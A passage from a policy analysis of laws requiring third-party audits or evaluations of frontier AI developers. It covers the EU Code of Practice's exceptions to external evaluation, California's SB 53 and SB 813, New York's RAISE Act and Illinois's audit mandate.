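Designation and registration can exclude unfit assessors, but the developer still chooses among the rest. Evidence on how that choice affects auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors.

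The researchers randomly assigned auditors to 233 plants and paid them centrally. They also had some of the auditors' measurements repeated, and later paid auditors more for accurate readings. A control group of plants kept the ordinary system.

Auditors under the new arrangements reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

The same incentive problem exists under SB 315 and the EU Code, where the developer picks and pays the assessor and can pick another next time. But the trial changed several things at once, so it does not show that central payment alone would have worked. Repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and it is easier to repeat a smoke measurement than an assessment of a safety framework. A second auditor can rerun a model evaluation if the records are good enough, but may reasonably disagree with the first about whether a deviation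 was "material".

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, and few auditors could serve them. Random assignment might give a developer an auditor that also works for its closest rival. Frontier audit reports will also be partly public, so a lenient auditor risks more embarrassment than one whose readings go only to a regulator.

Licensing alone would not reproduce the Gujarat reform. The draft Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have a federal centre license and discipline IVOs, but according to the Assembly committee's summary, developers would still hire the IVO. The committee also quotes a proposal from the AI developer Anthropic that is closer to the Gujarat reform on payment. It suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Developers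 could still choose their assessors under pooled funding, and assessors would then want to be chosen again.

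## When no qualified assessor can be found

A qualification test can be so strict that no assessor passes it. The developer then cannot meet its duty, and the authorities must either punish it for a shortage it did not cause or let its model go unchecked. A loose test makes this less likely. Almost any audit firm could have qualified under SB 1047, and in Illinois an accounting firm can contract for the technical expertise it lacks.

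SB 1047 had no exception for a developer that could not find an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 appears to have none either, so from 2028 a developer without an auditor would have to rely on the Attorney General choosing not to sue. Both texts instead delayed the start of the audit duty. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 do not require any company to hire an assessor, so the problem does not arise under them.

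The EU Code exempts a signatory from using an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the signatory searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

### The similar-model exception

A signatory that wants to use this exception starts by choosing a safe reference model. Under Appendix 2.1 of the Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, the reference model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

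- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
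- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

The signatory then compares its new model with the reference model. Appendix 2.2 also sets three conditions:

- The signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks" (quick standard tests), within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
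- The signatory knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

The signatory must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

Suppose a developer releases a cheaper version of last year's model, and it scores 58% on a virology benchmark where the old model scored 62%. The developer can probably skip external evaluation for biological risk. The comparison is separate for each risk, so if the new version is much better at finding flaws in software, the developer still needs an external evaluator for cyberattacks. A company's most capable new model will rarely qualify, because companies build such models to score higher than the last one.

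A model released before July 2025 can be a reference model even if no outsider tested it. A new model exempted from external evaluation by comparison with that model could apparently become the reference for the next one, once it has completed the rest of the assessment. If each of five successive models gained two points on a benchmark, the last would score ten points above the original, although no single gain looked material. The AI Office could argue that the total gain is a reasonable ground for doubting the latest reference model, but it would have to notice the pattern across several Model Reports.

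A reference model can also lose its status, for example if researchers find that it gives more help with weapons than its developer believed. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the signatory to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

### The failed-search exception

The other exception applies when a signatory fails to appoint an adequately qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts". The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. The signatory must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. The Code does not specify what the notice should contain, but it is presumably meant to give candidates time to prepare.

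If the signatory still appoints nobody, it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable. Under Measure 7.4, it must also include a justification in the Model Report for using the exception.

For example, a signatory's own tests might put a model just below its limit for help with biological weapons. The signatory might release the model unchanged if an outside evaluator agreed with that result. If it can't find an evaluator, it should allow for the possibility that its tests missed something, perhaps by strengthening the safeguards or restricting who can use the model. The Code does not specify how much allowance to make, and signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a signatory whose tests came out far below the limit might change nothing.

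A signatory that relies on the exception does not have to postpone the release or keep searching for an evaluator afterwards. The duty to find one presumably returns with the next full risk assessment. Until then, outside scrutiny depends on the evaluators who receive free access after release under Measure 3.5.

### Whether a developer could fail on purpose

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) includes a drafting principle that measures should be robust against "any attempts of circumvention". The failed-search exception does not fully satisfy that principle, because the signatory runs the search itself and is excused if it finds no qualified assessor.

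A signatory might fail to find a qualified evaluator because its criteria are too narrow. A call for a virologist with a doctorate, five years' experience of testing models and a high-security facility might attract no eligible applicants. But those demands go beyond the Code's conditions on expertise, information security and confidentiality. If the signatory turned away an applicant who met the Code's conditions, it could not truthfully claim a shortage of qualified evaluators. It would have a better excuse if the wording of the call had discouraged everyone from applying, because no rejected applicant could complain.

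A signatory could also start too late. The Code does not define "early", but its two time periods give a rough minimum. A public call takes 20 business days, and the Code suggests at least another 20 for most evaluations. To fit in both, a signatory would have to open its call at least 40 business days (eight weeks) before release, or ten weeks before if it needs two weeks to choose an evaluator and agree terms. The AI Office could reasonably regard a call opened much later than that as not "early".

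A call that offered evaluators three days with a heavily restricted model would plainly offer less than the Code requires. A low fee, or a demand to approve the evaluator's findings before publication, is harder to challenge because the Code neither sets a minimum fee nor forbids such a demand. If every candidate declined because of the fee or the approval demand, the signatory would literally have failed to appoint an evaluator. But the Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of their safety purpose supports a stricter reading, under which a search counts only if a competent evaluator could realistically have accepted the offer.

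The AI Office can ask for the signatory's records and compare the terms in its call for evaluators with those other signatories offered. Evaluators who declined can also tell the Office why. A sham search would be risky because the field is small and the likely candidates know one another, but a half-hearted search that started slightly late and offered slightly too little would be much safer for the signatory. The Code could have made this harder by requiring signatories to list all applicants and explain why each was not appointed.

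### From "expert testing" to Appendix 3.5

Under the first draft of the Code, from November 2024, a public body could have done the testing if no private evaluator was suitable. Sub-Measure 17.1, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The article raised the question of whether the Office had the expertise. In the final Code, Appendix 3.5 mentions the Office only as a source of help for smaller signatories.

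The Decoder also pointed out that the draft went further than the AI Act. A recital to the Act refers to testing models, as appropriate, "through internal or independent external testing", so it does not require external testing. Companies relied on the same recital in their objections.

The German parliament's lobby register names some of those companies. One entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists submissions that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economics ministry. In February 2025 the subsidiary sent *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which objected to giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" model access, computing budgets and engineering support on request. The submission did not discuss evaluators' qualifications.

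The third draft of the Code covered external assessment before and after release in Measures II.11.1 and II.11.2, and evaluators' qualifications and access in Measure II.4.11. In April, Microsoft responded with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asking for external assessment to be optional. The company argued that nobody had yet developed standards for judging an evaluator's readiness and quality, and that fixing criteria too soon could exclude people with unusual backgrounds. It made the same complaint about credentials, such as a PhD, for companies' internal testing teams. The final Code still mentions a PhD, but only as one of several indicative qualifications.

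Google's German subsidiary listed six submissions, one of them 102 pages long, in Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). According to the entry, Google generally wants a Code with obligations that companies can implement and that match the legal requirements. The entry does not mention evaluators' qualifications. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked for the opposite of what Microsoft wanted. Its entry, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), calls for the Code to require assessment by qualified and independent third parties.

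Campaigners disagreed about whether the third draft was an improvement. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that it let companies avoid external assessment by citing their internal expertise or assessments of "similarly safe" models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards were much weaker than in the first draft but welcomed changes since the second that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from external assessment. Both could be right, because a defined exemption limits a company's discretion but still lets some companies avoid assessment.

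Appendix 3.5 of the final text requires external evaluation "in addition to" internal evaluation, so having internal expertise no longer exempts a provider. Microsoft had proposed encouraging external assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked expertise of its own, and it could find qualified assessors. The first and third conditions resemble the final Code's exceptions, but the Code requires a signatory to have an external evaluation unless it can show that an exception applies, whereas Microsoft's proposal would never have required one. Microsoft was nonetheless among the companies that committed to signing the Code by 30 July 2025, according to the chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

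### Who was testing models in late 2025

Microsoft had also argued that expert outside assessors of these risks "are few". The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives an idea of how few by comparing the outside testing of eight companies' models before release. It uses published documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Access and time reported |
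|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft's AI Red Team, and the US and UK governments' AI institutes | Up to a version without safety training or filters; longest continuous access two to three weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Snapshots of the model before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None by name | Queries only, with safety filters off; longest continuous access three to five weeks |
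| xAI, Grok-4 | None by name | Up to a version without safety training or filters; longest access more than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Up to a version without safety training or filters; no limit on the number of queries |

The comparison found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This does not show that anyone used the failed-search exception. Meta refused to sign the Code, and it released Llama 4 before the Code existed.

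The table lists ten organisations by name. Three are government bodies, and one is Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI. Illinois's ban on financial interests would disqualify Microsoft as OpenAI's auditor. Under the Code, the question would be whether Microsoft depends on OpenAI, which it could have difficulty denying because it builds products on OpenAI's models. That leaves six private organisations, and not all cover every risk. SecureBio tested for biological risk, Pattern Labs for hacking, and METR and Apollo Research for behaviour related to loss of control.

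The Code requires signatories to consider large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, but none of the named testers gave this as its subject. A signatory that said it could find no qualified assessor would therefore be more believable for this risk than for cyberattacks, where two governments and a private specialist were already testing models.

These testers often had less time than the Code suggests. The longest continuous access to GPT-5 was three weeks, or 15 business days, while the Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. The UK institute received access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. Shorter access does not by itself breach the Code, because 20 days is an example and evaluators can design some of their tests beforehand. But it suggests that the timetable, as well as the number of evaluators,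 limited the amount of outside testing.

Restrictions on publication were also common. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported that evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its system card, the document it publishes about a model's risks and testing, although METR published its full report. An evaluator that refused such terms on principle would have had fewer clients, so a company could make an off-putting offer without departing far from normal practice.

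The public may not learn that a signatory has relied on the failed-search exception, because the signatory gives its justification to the AI Office and may never publish it. Outsiders may learn little even when testing takes place. Google DeepMind, for example, chose not to name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot check their credentials.

### Whether the profession exists yet

Industry groups have cited the shortage of assessors to argue against compulsory outside checks. Microsoft thought mandatory external assessment would use up limited risk-management resources without clear value. CCIA, a technology lobby group, complained to Euronews (2025) about "burdensome external risk assessments" in the third draft. In California, the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance objected that AI auditing lacked settled standards.

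These objections claim that both standards and evaluators are lacking, and the evidence is stronger for the lack of standards. Evaluators existed in 2025, since OpenAI alone named nine organisations, but they had no common qualification or professional body to vouch for them. This makes it harder for a signatory to compare candidates, but does not prevent it from hiring one.

Suppose five signatories each release three models a year that need external evaluation, and each model needs a separate evaluation for each of four risks. That makes 60 evaluations a year. If each takes 20 business days, a team working 220 days a year could complete 11, so six teams could do the work. The real number would be higher, because rival companies often release models within weeks of each other and a team that understands hacking may know nothing about pathogens. Even so, the Code needs dozens of specialist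 teams at most, and its third draft assumed that only a small number of models and providers would be covered.

interface (2025), a European think tank, replied to the shortage argument by pointing to the effect of the rule itself. It wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search, and argued that the certainty of demand would draw new evaluators into the market. The final Code's example of 20 business days is also four weeks. The argument is plausible, since a firm is more likely to hire a virologist if it knows that several large companies will need one every year. But the failed-search exception weakens that certainty. A signatory that finds no evaluator can go ahead without one, so an investor in a new evaluation firm can't count on its business.

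Few of the organisations in the Future of Life Institute's comparison would be obvious candidates for the Illinois audit, because they test models rather than check compliance. But accounting firms that bid for it will need people who understand frontier models. The same few specialists could work both as subcontractors for Illinois auditors and as evaluators under the Code.

### The delayed start in the American texts

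American legislators gave auditors time to prepare by postponing the first audits. The dates vary by several years.

| Text and version | Date of the text | First audits due | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | August 2024 | 2026 | About 16 months |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | July 2025 | 2030 | Almost four and a half years |
| SB 315, enacted | July 2026 | 2028 | Almost 18 months |

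California's notice period was much longer in SB 53 than in SB 1047, although more evaluators were working in 2025 than when legislators wrote SB 1047. SB 53's 2030 date never took effect because legislators removed the audit clause before passing the bill. Illinois chose a notice period close to SB 1047's.

A delay has one advantage over the Code's exception, because audit firms can plan for the date it ends. An audit firm in Illinois knows that every large frontier developer will need an auditor in 2028, so it can recruit specialists during 2027 with some confidence of finding clients. The Code's exception has no end date, so a signatory could still rely on it in 2030.

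However, a delay can't guarantee that auditors will be ready. Nobody will gain experience with frontier compliance audits until companies have to buy them, so the first auditors will be beginners whether they start in 2028 or 2030. A longer delay mainly gives standard-setters more time, and a wait of four and a half years would leave several generations of models unaudited at the recent pace of releases.

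The delay also applies to every developer, even those that could find an auditor sooner. A company with a complex framework and strict security might need a year to prepare for its first audit, while another could hire an accounting firm and two specialists within months. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after 2028 gets only 90 days before the Illinois duty applies. That might be enough if a market has formed by then, but it is a short time to choose an auditor and check it for financial interests. SB 315 has no exception for a company that searches for an auditor and finds the few qualified firms fully booked.

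## How California's audit mandate was written, delayed and dropped

California's legislators passed an audit mandate for frontier developers in SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 they added a weaker mandate to SB 53 and removed it within about seven weeks. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. In 2026 the state enacted two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

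### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

The enrolled version of SB 1047 kept its annual audit. Wiener had first proposed a new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers, but in August 2024, before the final vote, legislators dropped it and placed the Board of Frontier Models inside the existing Government Operations Agency.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, he gave three main reasons:

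- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even for its most basic functions.
- It lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

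None of these passages mentions auditing. The first objection affects the audit indirectly, since yearly audits of the largest developers would miss a dangerous model from a small company, but that is a reason to audit more companies. The third objection arguably favours audits, which would have produced evidence on how developers manage risk in practice. Newsom also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences, so legislators could reasonably propose an audit clause again.

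### The working group's case for outside assessment

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025.

The working group supported more disclosure by developers but thought disclosure had a limit, because a company can disclose only what it knows. In passages the committee reproduces, the group called third-party risk assessment "essential" for filling the gaps. It argued that thousands of outsiders were willing to look for risks, far more than any developer employed or hired, and that their more varied backgrounds would help them notice problems the company had missed. They would also have no commercial or contractual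 ties to the developer.

These arguments apply more to people who test models than to auditors who check a company's records. A compliance audit doesn't need thousands of participants. The working group also distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors". An auditor that a developer hires has a contract with the developer, so it would lack the contractual independence that the group praised, even if it were honest and had no investments in the company.

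Another of the group's arguments fits a compliance audit better. If outsiders verify what companies publish about safety, companies will find it harder to hide that they have fallen behind their rivals, and will have more reason to improve. The group hoped this would produce a "race to the top". An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its published procedures could contribute to that, provided the public learns the result.

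The working group also suggested that stronger outside assessment of the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harms, could have helped policymakers make better decisions. The committee wrote that earlier independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. That is a much bolder claim, since governments had plenty of independent climate science and often failed to act on it.

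### The audit clause of July 2025

The version of SB 53 dated 8 July 2025 had no audit requirement. For a hearing on 16 July, the committee proposed one, citing the working group, and Wiener accepted it. From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to retain an "independent third-party auditor" at least once a year.

The auditor would have reported on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol, which the final law calls a frontier AI framework. This audit would have been narrower than the one in SB 1047, which covered duties set by the state.

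The auditor would also have listed any parts of the protocol too unclear to tell whether the developer had complied. This addressed a weakness of auditing a developer against its own promises, since it can make them too vague to break. But the clause did not require the developer to rewrite vague promises.

The text covered qualifications briefly, requiring the auditor to employ or contract with at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in the safety of foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks). Illinois later used similar wording about technical experts. The July clause did not define "independent" or mention best practices.

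The public would have learned little from these audits. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent a "high-level summary" to the Attorney General within 30 days. Under the amendments the committee printed, these summaries would have been exempt from public-records requests, and the Attorney General's annual public report would have contained only anonymised and aggregated information, although the committee wrote that the summary would appear in it. A reader might have learned that one of five developers had broken its protocol, but not which one. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required each developer to publish a redacted audit report.

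The penalties were also weak. An auditor that broke the rules faced a maximum penalty of $10,000, compared with what appears to be $50,000 for a first violation under SB 1047. A developer that knowingly skipped the audit faced at most $100,000, unless the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A thorough audit might well have cost more than $100,000. For an unknowing violation that created no such risk, the limit was $10,000, and a first offender could avoid paying by correcting the problem within 30 days.

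The committee set the start date at 2030 because of doubts that there would be enough auditors. In March 2025, commenters on a draft of the working group's report had described third-party evaluation as immature, citing a lack of standards and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. The committee replied that governments should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces do not, and that a mandate with a long lead time would do so. It also compared unchecked self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

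That comparison supports having an outside check, but not delaying it until 2030. The committee could have started in 2027 or 2028 with a limited audit, such as one that checked only whether required tests had taken place. An experienced compliance auditor could already have done such simple checks, but the committee postponed them too.

### How the clause disappeared

Legislators had probably removed the audit requirement by 2 September 2025. In July, the committee summarised its amendments in six points, and the sixth was the audit. A floor analysis of the 2 September version, *SB 53* (2025), repeats the first five almost word for word and omits the sixth. The omission is good evidence but not proof, because the analysis also contains outdated material, such as a statement that the bill left the penalty unspecified.

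The clause was certainly gone by 5 September. The floor analysis of that version, *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 "recent amendments", beginning with the omission of "independent audits starting in 2030". The list also includes the increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million, which the analysis of the 2 September version had already mentioned. It therefore covers more than the final round of changes, which is consistent with the earlier date for the audit's removal.

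The Assembly then referred SB 53 back to its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, according to a CalMatters floor transcript. In *SB 53* (2025), a new analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the committee explained that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and noted that the audit requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

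The committee did not identify who had objected to the audit. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the whole bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators made further changes. In the passages the committee quotes from their September letter, these three groups criticised the bill's focus on developer size, penalties, whistleblower rules and protection of confidential information, but did not mention audits.

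The timing of the letters may explain why. The Chamber of Progress wrote about the bill before the committee added the audit, and the three groups wrote their September letter after legislators had removed it. Neither letter would show any lobbying against the clause in between. In opposing AB 1405 that summer, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards, so it may well have made the same point about SB 53. But the committee's analysis does not show that it did.

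Legislators removed much more than the audit. The table compares three stages of the bill.

| Provision | 8 July version | Amendments proposed for 16 July | 5 September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | None | From 2030 | None |
| Minimum revenue of a large developer | None | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | Unspecified | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
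| Published details about outside assessors of a new model | Access, independence and restrictions | Access, independence and restrictions | Extent of their involvement |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two changes matter for assessors even without an audit mandate. In July, the bill would have required a developer that used an outside assessor to publish how much access the assessor had before release, whether it was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on its work or its freedom to speak. A reader could have distinguished a month of testing by an unconnected laboratory from two days by a business partner. By September, the bill only required the developer to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

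The July text would also have prohibited contracts that stopped a firm working on catastrophic risk from reporting dangers or violations to the Attorney General. In September, the committee warned that the bill no longer gave red-teamers and auditors whistleblower protection. An outside tester bound by a confidentiality agreement would have to rely on other laws or on whatever its contract allowed.

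One change made the bill stricter. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, and the September text added an explicit duty to comply with it. A large developer that fails to comply with its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But without an auditor, the Attorney General must learn of a breach in some other way, perhaps from an employee or after an accident.

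The AI developer Anthropic supported the September version. In a letter the committee quotes, the company wrote that SB 53 put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. In July the same committee had argued that verification required a third party. Disclosure allows some verification, since outsiders can compare a company's published promises with its published reports, but it does not help them discover that the company's internal records contradict both.

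### Describing third parties instead of hiring them

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check whether its safeguards work.

This duty predates the audit, so legislators did not write it as a replacement. The 8 July version already required developers to explain "the extent to which, and how" they would use third parties, and the committee kept that requirement when it added the audit. In September, legislators removed the audit and kept the requirement in simpler words.

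A law that only requires developers to describe their use of third parties does not need to define who is qualified, because developers do not have to hire anyone. Under SB 53, a developer that uses a government laboratory to test for biological risk, one that uses a consultancy it partly owns, and one that uses nobody can all comply by describing what they do. If the law defined a qualified third party, it would first have to specify what happens when a developer uses an unqualified one, and under a disclosure rule the only consequence might be a different label in the report.

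The ban on false statements is a limited check on those labels. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the second developer called its consultancy "fully independent", the Attorney General could argue that it had misled the public. The developer would have a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. That defence might succeed because there is no legal definition of independence, although part-ownership would make the claim hard to defend.

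A developer can also set binding auditor qualifications for itself. If it promises in its framework to have an annual audit by a firm with no financial ties to the company, the duty to comply with the framework makes that promise enforceable. The law would then penalise the developer for hiring one of its investors as its auditor, but would not penalise a rival that had made no such promise. This gives a cautious company a reason to keep its description of the audit vague.

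A developer that had trouble finding an auditor could also withdraw the promise before the next audit was due. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

### Two laws for auditors in 2026

While the privacy committee was adding an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was also promoting AB 1405, her bill to create a registry of AI auditors. SB 53 would have guaranteed auditors clients from 2030, and AB 1405 would have set rules for the auditors.

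AB 1405 did not become law that year. TechEquity Action supported it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance opposed it. The Chamber was still opposed in July 2026.

Amendments relaxed some of the bill's rules on auditing standards, financial interests and job moves, but extended the registry to voluntary audits. The registry can therefore cover a frontier developer's auditor even though SB 53 no longer requires an audit.

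SB 813 changed more, from a plan to certify AI models and give their developers some protection from lawsuits to a law that lets companies choose whether to use an independent verification organization (IVO).

Without the legal protection, developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit. Suppose a customer sues a developer over a cyberattack carried out with its model. Under a strong liability shield, certification might have ended some claims early. Under the signed law, the court can consider an audit that follows a recognised standard as evidence, but the customer can still win by showing that the developer was careless. Removing the shield also reduces a danger of the earlier approach, that developers would look for the most lenient certifier to obtain immunity.

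Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026, almost two years after he vetoed SB 1047. California leaves frontier audits voluntary, so demand for them there will have to come from other sources, such as customers, insurers or the Illinois mandate.

If California's legislators revive the mandate, they will have more to build on than in 2024. They could require developers to hire either an auditor registered under AB 1405 or an IVO designated under SB 813. Registration does not involve a competence check before an auditor starts work, so a mandate that relied on the registry would need a further requirement. This could be the rule in the July 2025 text that every audit involve both a compliance expert and a specialist in model safety.

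## How New York dropped its audit clause and Illinois enacted one

New York's RAISE Act required audits when it was introduced in March 2025, but reports conflict on whether it still did when legislators passed it that June. After the vote, eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the bill's duties for large AI companies. But MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported that amendments had removed two of the bill's four key requirements, leaving those on safety plans and major security incidents.

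Legislators removed the audit duty from the RAISE Act before passing it. New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time legislators amend and reprint it, and they passed the B print. Neither S6953-B, as published by the New York State Senate, nor the Assembly's matching bill, A6453-B, has an audit clause. The audit duty was originally in section 1421(4), which in the B print covers the reporting of safety incidents. A later law confirms that the B print passed, because it repeals the article "as proposed in legislative bills numbers S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B" (New York State Senate copy).

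The Assembly removed the audit clause between March and 12 June 2025, when it amended its bill twice. According to the committee dates on LegiPlex, it produced the first amended version (the A print) before the Science and Technology Committee approved the bill on 29 May, and the second (the B print) while the bill was before the Codes Committee, which approved it on 12 June. The clause is certainly missing from the B print, but legislators may already have cut it from the A print.

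The B print kept two references to third parties. A developer's safety protocol still had to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the Act, although the Act no longer imposed duties on any third party. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, but no outside assessor had a right to see those records.

### Objections to the audit and the December negotiation

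Legislators did not explain in the bill why they removed the clause, but technology groups had opposed it. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter, argued that requirements including "annual independent audits" would add friction and delay to the release of new models, create a barrier to entry, and hurt upstart developers most.

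Neither argument fits the audit well. A separate subdivision set out what a developer had to do before releasing a model, so a company would not have had to wait for its annual audit before a release. As for upstarts, the B print applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and even a $1 million audit would have cost less than 1% of that. The letter may still have influenced legislators, but it does not show why they removed the clause.

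The B print still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An outside audit would have been especially useful for enforcing that ban, since without one the Attorney General would have depended on the developer's own account of its tests.

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with that of California's SB 53, which had lost its audit clause in September. New York's bill had already lost its audit requirement before her proposal, so she did not remove it. But switching to California's text made the requirement harder to restore, because developers could now object that an audit would make New York's law differ from California's.

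Legislators accepted most of the Californian structure but won back some of what they wanted. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, with powers to enforce the law, issue regulations and publish an annual report on AI safety. The document also lists more detailed safety plans and wider access to reports of critical safety incidents. The law kept the B print's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California normally allows 15 days. In return, legislators gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models, and the maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

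The final text is broader than the B print on misuse. The B print counted harm from a person's misuse of a model only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" and the misuse was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final law dropped both conditions.

Hochul signed the B print in December on the understanding that legislators would replace it. They did so in 2026 with a chapter amendment, a bill that makes changes agreed with the governor at signing. The amendment repealed the whole article and inserted a new one before the original took effect.

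### What New York's final law requires of third parties

The new article requires a large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it handles several subjects. These include standards, risk thresholds, safeguards and "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. As in California, a developer that uses no third parties can apparently comply by saying so.

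An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that this leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion, and calls for mandatory independent assessment. The criticism is accurate, although the new state office could probably improve matters slightly by using its regulatory power to require more detail about third parties, such as how much access they had or whether the developer had invested in them. A regulation forcing developers to hire an auditor would be much easier to challenge in court, since legislators removed that duty from the bill and later chose to require only a description.

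Senator Andrew Gounardes's pending bill, S10373, would restore a compulsory outside check, and the New York State Assembly has a matching version, A11636. The "third party verifier" in these bills would do more than check compliance. One provision deals with inconsistencies between the verifier's findings and what appears to be the developer's account of the catastrophic risk from a model, how it manages that risk, and whether it complies with its framework. A verifier could therefore have to decide whether a developer had understated a danger, even if the developer had followed its framework exactly.

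The verifier would also see more than an auditor under the original RAISE Act, who could see unredacted materials as necessary for the audit. According to the New York State Senate's text of S10373, a verifier could see everything the developer had submitted to the new state office, unredacted versions of what it had published, and any other materials reasonably necessary for the assessment. The verifier could use the filings to check whether what the developer had told the state matched its internal records.

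### Illinois revives the clause

Illinois legislators had been considering audits since 2025, when House bill HB 3506 proposed independent auditors for developers. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 3312, on 3 February 2026. FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* page shows that the bill went to a subcommittee on AI and social media later that month and then received two committee deadlines, but no recorded vote.

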